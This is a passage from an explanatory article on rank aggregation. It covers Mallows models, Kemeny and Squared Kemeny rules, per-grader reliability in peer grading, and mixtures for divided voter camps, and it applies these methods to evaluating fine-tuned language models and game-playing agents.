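This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulations also failed for the dots. Workers on that task mentioned no special strategies, and Mao and colleagues had expected them to be about equally good at it.

### A separate reliability for each grader

If voters differ in skill, we can give each of them a separate spread parameter. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) did this for a university class of about 170 students who graded each other's projects. Each student graded about seven of the 42 posters and four of the 44 written reports. The grades were numbers from 1 to 10, but the method uses only the order they imply.

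The method alternates between estimating the ranking and updating each grader's reliability. When estimating the ranking, it weights each grader's disagreements by that grader's reliability, as in weighted Kemeny. It then updates the reliabilities according to how far each grader is from that ranking. A prior keeps the reliability finite for a grader who agrees with the ranking completely. To save time, the method fills the ranking greedily from the top, so it may miss the exact weighted Kemeny ranking.

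Raman and Joachims tested the method by adding ten artificial "lazy" graders who graded at random. For the posters, it placed all ten among the 20 least reliable graders. For the reports, it caught around 70 to 80 percent of them. Each grader ranked only four reports, so a random grader had a fair chance of looking reliable. A random order has at most a sixth of its pairs wrong 17 percent of the time with four items, but 1.5 percent of the time with seven.

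The resulting rankings were about as good as professional grading. Most of the methods, including those based on the Mallows model, disagreed with the final grades on 20 to 30 percent of the pairs. The teaching assistants disagreed with each other on 34 percent of the pairs for the reports and 47.5 percent for the posters, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Averaging the numerical grades also did surprisingly well, and adding lazy graders usually had little effect on the accuracy of the rankings. Estimating each grader's reliability was therefore more useful for assessing the graders than for ranking the projects.

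"Reliability" here means agreement with the other graders. A student who noticed a serious flaw that everyone else missed would get a low score.

### Two firm camps

Now suppose that the voters are all careful but hold opposite views. Of 100 voters, 60 vote abcde and 40 vote edcba. In every pair, 60 voters prefer the alphabetically earlier candidate, so the Kemeny ranking is abcde. Its score is 400, because each of the 40 minority voters disagrees with it on all ten pairs.

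The average distance from the Kemeny ranking is 4, out of a possible 10. Matching the expected distance of a Mallows model to this average gives φ = 0.78 and θ = 0.24. These values describe very unsure voters, who misorder 40 percent of the pairs on average, close to the 50 percent expected from random voting. But none of the actual voters is unsure, and each gives exactly the same ranking as 39 or 59 others.

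| Vote | Votes cast | Votes expected at φ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| abcde | 60 | 2.5 |
| edcba | 40 | 0.2 |
| the other 118 rankings | 0 | 97.3 |

If the two camps were the same size, every pair would be tied. All 120 rankings would be Kemeny rankings and the estimate of θ would be zero, as for a large group that votes uniformly at random. No one could distinguish the two situations from the pairwise vote matrix alone.

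The full ballots can distinguish a divided group from random voters. In a divided group, everyone who places a above b also places c above d, whereas random voters who place a above b are evenly split on c and d. A simple check is to count how many votes lie at each distance from the Kemeny ranking. Here there are 60 votes at distance 0, 40 at distance 10 and none in between, which no single Mallows model would produce.

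Estimating a separate reliability for each voter, as Raman and Joachims do, would make the problem worse, because their method would rate the 40 minority voters as unreliable and give them even less weight.

### Fitting several central rankings

A Mallows mixture describes a divided group with several central rankings, one for each camp. If camp i contains a share wᵢ of the voters and has the central ranking rᵢ, then

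P(vote) = w₁φ^d(vote, r₁)/Z + … + w_k φ^d(vote, r_k)/Z.

For the 100 voters, two central rankings with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and a φ of practically zero reproduce the votes exactly.

Mao and Wu (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, explain that the camps can in principle be recovered from the votes if all camps share a known φ. This follows from a result that Don Zagier proved in mathematical physics in 1992. He used a square table with a row and a column for every ranking, where the entry for each pair of rankings is φᵈ. He showed that the table's determinant is never zero for φ between 0 and 1, so no row is a combination of the others. Each row is a Mallows distribution multiplied by Z, so two different mixtures can't produce the same vote probabilities. If each camp has its own unknown φ, different mixtures can produce the same probabilities. With only two candidates, for example,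 the votes show only the share who prefer a, and many pairs of camps could produce that share.

In 2014, Awasthi and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding the central rankings of two camps of voters, and in 2018 Liu and Moitra extended the result to any fixed number of camps. The number of votes sufficient for either algorithm grows as a power of the number of candidates, m. Mao and Wu reduced this growth to log m, which is the same as for a single central ranking and the slowest possible for any method.

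However, their constant is so large that, for two camps, the theorem requires a number of votes with more than 500 billion digits. The theorem shows that long lists are no great obstacle to finding the camps, but it is no use for deciding how many people to survey.

Mao and Wu's other result concerns noise. For a fixed number of candidates and camps of equal size, they worked out how the number of votes must grow as φ approaches 1:

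| Camps | Votes needed grow like | Effect of halving 1 − φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1 − φ)² | 4 times as many votes |
| 2 or 3 | 1/(1 − φ)⁴ | 16 times |
| 4 to 7 | 1/(1 − φ)⁶ | 64 times |

The exponent rises by 2 each time the number of camps doubles. (They proved that this many votes is enough for up to 255 camps and conjecture it for more.)

The case of two equal camps shows where the exponent comes from. Let their central rankings be abcd and dcba, with φ = 0.9. With only the first camp, 52.6 percent of voters would place a above b, an excess of 2.6 percentage points over random voting. With both camps, the excess on any single pair disappears, so we have to look at two pairs at once. The share of voters who place a above b and c above d, or do neither, is 50.14 percent, compared with 50 percent for random voters. An excess of 2.6 points equals one standard error with 361 votes, but an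 excess of 0.14 points needs about 130,000, which is 361 squared. (At φ = 0.5 the same two numbers are 9 and 81.)

With more camps, we have to look at more pairs at once. Each comparison can rule out at least half of the remaining camps, so about log₂ k comparisons single out one of k camps, and one more gives that camp's order for a new pair. Each added comparison multiplies the signal by a factor proportional to 1 − φ, and the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the signal.

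A good fit does not prove that the camps exist. Adding a central ranking never worsens the best fit, and with enough of them a mixture can reproduce any set of votes. Three central rankings with no noise fit the 13 votes of the running example perfectly, but they only restate the ballots. A mixture also describes the camps without giving the group a joint decision.

### Giving the minority a share of the pairs

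The 40 voters in the example have no influence on Kemeny's median ranking, but they do affect his other proposal, the mean ranking, which minimizes the sum of squared distances. Patrick Lederer, Dominik Peters and Tomasz Wąs studied the mean ranking in 2024 as the Squared Kemeny rule.

Lederer and colleagues consider cases where the "voters" are weighted criteria. If we rank hotels by price, with a weight of 51 percent, and by location, with a weight of 49 percent, Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking and ignores location. They argue that a criterion with 51 percent of the weight should have about 51 percent of the influence.

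For two opposite camps, the Squared Kemeny rule does exactly this, apart from rounding. Let M be the number of pairs and let the larger camp have a share w of the voters. Any ranking agrees with exactly one of the camps on each pair, so a ranking at distance x from the larger camp is at distance M − x from the smaller one. Kemeny's rule minimizes

wx + (1 − w)(M − x),

which is smallest at x = 0 whenever w is above one half. The Squared Kemeny rule minimizes

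wx² + (1 − w)(M − x)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (1 − w)M. The smaller camp's preference therefore prevails on a fraction 1 − w of the pairs, which equals its share of the voters. In the example, that is four of the ten pairs.

Lederer and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the result can be from any group of identical votes, given the size of the group. They characterized the rule by axioms, much as Young and Levenglick had for Kemeny's rule, but with a proportionality condition in place of the Condorcet condition.

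The calculation for two camps fixes how many pairs the minority wins, but not which ones. Twenty rankings are at distance 4 from abcde, and all of them tie under the Squared Kemeny rule. They include eabcd, which puts the majority's last choice first, and bcdea, which puts the majority's first choice last. Although 60 percent of the voters want a first, only five of the twenty rankings put it there, and only one puts e first. If the ranking is used to fill a single post, a proportional share of the pairs can be worth very little to either camp.

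This is one reason to report the majority's ranking as well. Another is that reversing the order of any pair in that ranking favors 40 voters over 60. Each of the twenty compromises reverses four pairs, which raises the total number of disagreements from 400 to 480.

The case for the majority's ranking is stronger if the votes are estimates of a true order. One camp may have misread the instructions and ranked the dot pictures from most to fewest. A compromise between a correct ranking and its reverse is certainly wrong. In the example, the compromise has four of the ten pairs wrong if the majority is right and six if the minority is right. The majority's ranking has either none or all ten wrong, but it has fewer wrong on average if the majority is more likely to be right than the minority.

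Squared Kemeny gives the most likely ranking if a vote's probability is proportional to e^(−θd²) instead of e^(−θd). But that model makes votes far from the truth even rarer than Mallows does, so it is an unlikely explanation for a group in which 40 percent of the votes are complete reversals. The argument for using squared Kemeny in a divided group like this is therefore based on fairness rather than likelihood.

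### Several consensus rankings instead of one

A group that doesn't have to act on a single ranking could publish several, with the share of voters behind each. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, call such a summary a consensus ranking distribution. Unlike a Mallows mixture, it doesn't assume that the votes behind each ranking follow a Mallows model.

The COAST algorithm starts with all the votes in one group, summarized by their Kemeny ranking. It then splits the group by a pair of candidates, a and b, separating the voters who rank a above b from the rest. It chooses the pair that leaves the voters within each new group as close to each other as possible, then splits the new groups in the same way. Finally, it computes a Kemeny ranking for each group.

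With the 60 and 40 opposed voters, a split on any pair separates the camps perfectly. The 13 voters are a more interesting case:

| Split | Groups | Average distance between voters in the same group, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| a or c | 6 abc; 5 bca and 2 cab | 0.51 |
| a or b | 6 abc and 2 cab; 5 bca | 0.53 |
| b or c | 6 abc and 5 bca; 2 cab | 0.92 |

COAST splits on a and c. The Kemeny rankings of the two groups are abc and bca, so the summary gives abc a weight of 6/13 and bca a weight of 7/13. The average distance from a vote to its group's ranking falls from 1.08 to 0.31. But bca gets the larger weight, even though abc has more votes and is the Kemeny ranking of all the votes together. The two cab voters are equally far from both rankings, and they count toward bca only because of the choice of split. Splitting on a and b instead would give the same average distance, but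 abc would get a weight of 8/13. The weights are therefore not a reliable way to choose a winner.

If the splitting goes on long enough, every distinct vote ends up in its own group and the summary is just a copy of the data. To prevent this, COAST stops splitting a group once the average distance between its voters falls below a threshold the user sets. Clémençon and Irurozki also suggest splitting further than necessary and then merging groups, with a penalty for each group that remains. In simulations with 50 items and eight well-separated Mallows components, the improvement levelled off at the correct number of groups.

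A quicker rule, which splits on the pair of items where opinion is most evenly divided, gave similar results. It took about 15 seconds for 150 items and eight components, compared with 18 minutes for the original rule.

Real preferences can be much less clearly grouped. On a survey of sushi preferences, COAST produced eight groups, each with 10 to 14 percent of the respondents. Half the average distance between two people's rankings in the same group was 8.7 to 9.0, compared with 11.25 for random rankings of ten items. The groups are a convenient way to divide the respondents, but their members agree much less than those of the camps in the 60–40 example.

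### Ranking language models and game-playing agents

AI researchers use the Mallows model both to summarize evaluations and to test evaluation methods. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used it to compare five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One was the base version, and the other four were trained on the preferences of differently chosen groups of people. The "Hard Panel" version, for example, used 145 people drawn by a lottery with demographic quotas, and "Full" used all 1,394 people in the data set.

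Sana and colleagues wrote 3,000 questions with the help of another language model, GPT-5.2, based on 75 principles chosen by a representative group of Americans. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, and ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled each time. This produced 15,000 rankings.

Both the Kemeny ranking and the fitted Mallows centre put the versions in this order: Hard Panel, US-Rep (a ready-made representative sample), Soft Panel (everyone, weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery), Full and Base. Sana and colleagues measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 samples from the data with replacement, computed the consensus for each and counted how often each version took each place.

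By Young's theorem, the Kemeny and Mallows methods must give the same ranking if both find the exact optimum, so their agreement does not independently confirm the result. The other methods, such as Borda, are a better check because they could have given a different order.

The win rates also test the Mallows model itself. In a Mallows model, any two neighbors in the central ranking appear in the correct order with the same probability, 1/(1 + φ). Hard Panel beat its neighbor US-Rep in 57.6 percent of the rankings, but Soft Panel beat its neighbor Full in only 52.0 percent. The first figure implies φ = 0.74 and the second φ = 0.92, and their 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, so a single φ can't describe both comparisons. This doesn't affect the order of the five versions, but any single fitted φ averages over a clear difference and a very small one.

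A bootstrap shows how much the consensus would vary with a different sample of similar data. It can't detect bias in GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 was the judge for all 15,000 rankings. It also doesn't measure the effect of which 145 people the lottery drew. Sana and colleagues trained the Hard Panel version on a single panel, and another draw might have given a better or worse model.

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) use the Mallows model to generate data with a known true ranking. The candidates are AI agents and the voters are tasks. They pick the true ranking of the agents at random and draw a ranking for each task from a Mallows model centered on it. They then give each agent an average score on each task, consistent with that task's ranking, and add random noise to every measurement. An evaluation method repeatedly chooses a task and two agents,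 sees one noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. They judge the method by how quickly its rankings get close to the true one.

Elo, the rating system from chess, was consistently reliable in these tests. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method that minimizes a smoothed Kendall tau distance, did about as well as Elo on the simulated data and significantly better on real results from agents that play Atari video games. When rankings on individual tasks differed strongly from the true ranking, methods learned faster if they chose tasks by proportional representation, so that different kinds of tasks all influenced the result.

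Lanctot and colleagues can measure errors exactly on simulated data because they know the true ranking. But their simulation uses a single true ranking for all the tasks. If some agents are good at puzzles and others at shooting games, the two groups of tasks will rank the agents differently, and a method that quickly finds the centre of a Mallows model may return a ranking that fits neither kind of game. As in any Mallows simulation, results for different numbers of agents are also comparable only if the dispersion parameter is normalized.
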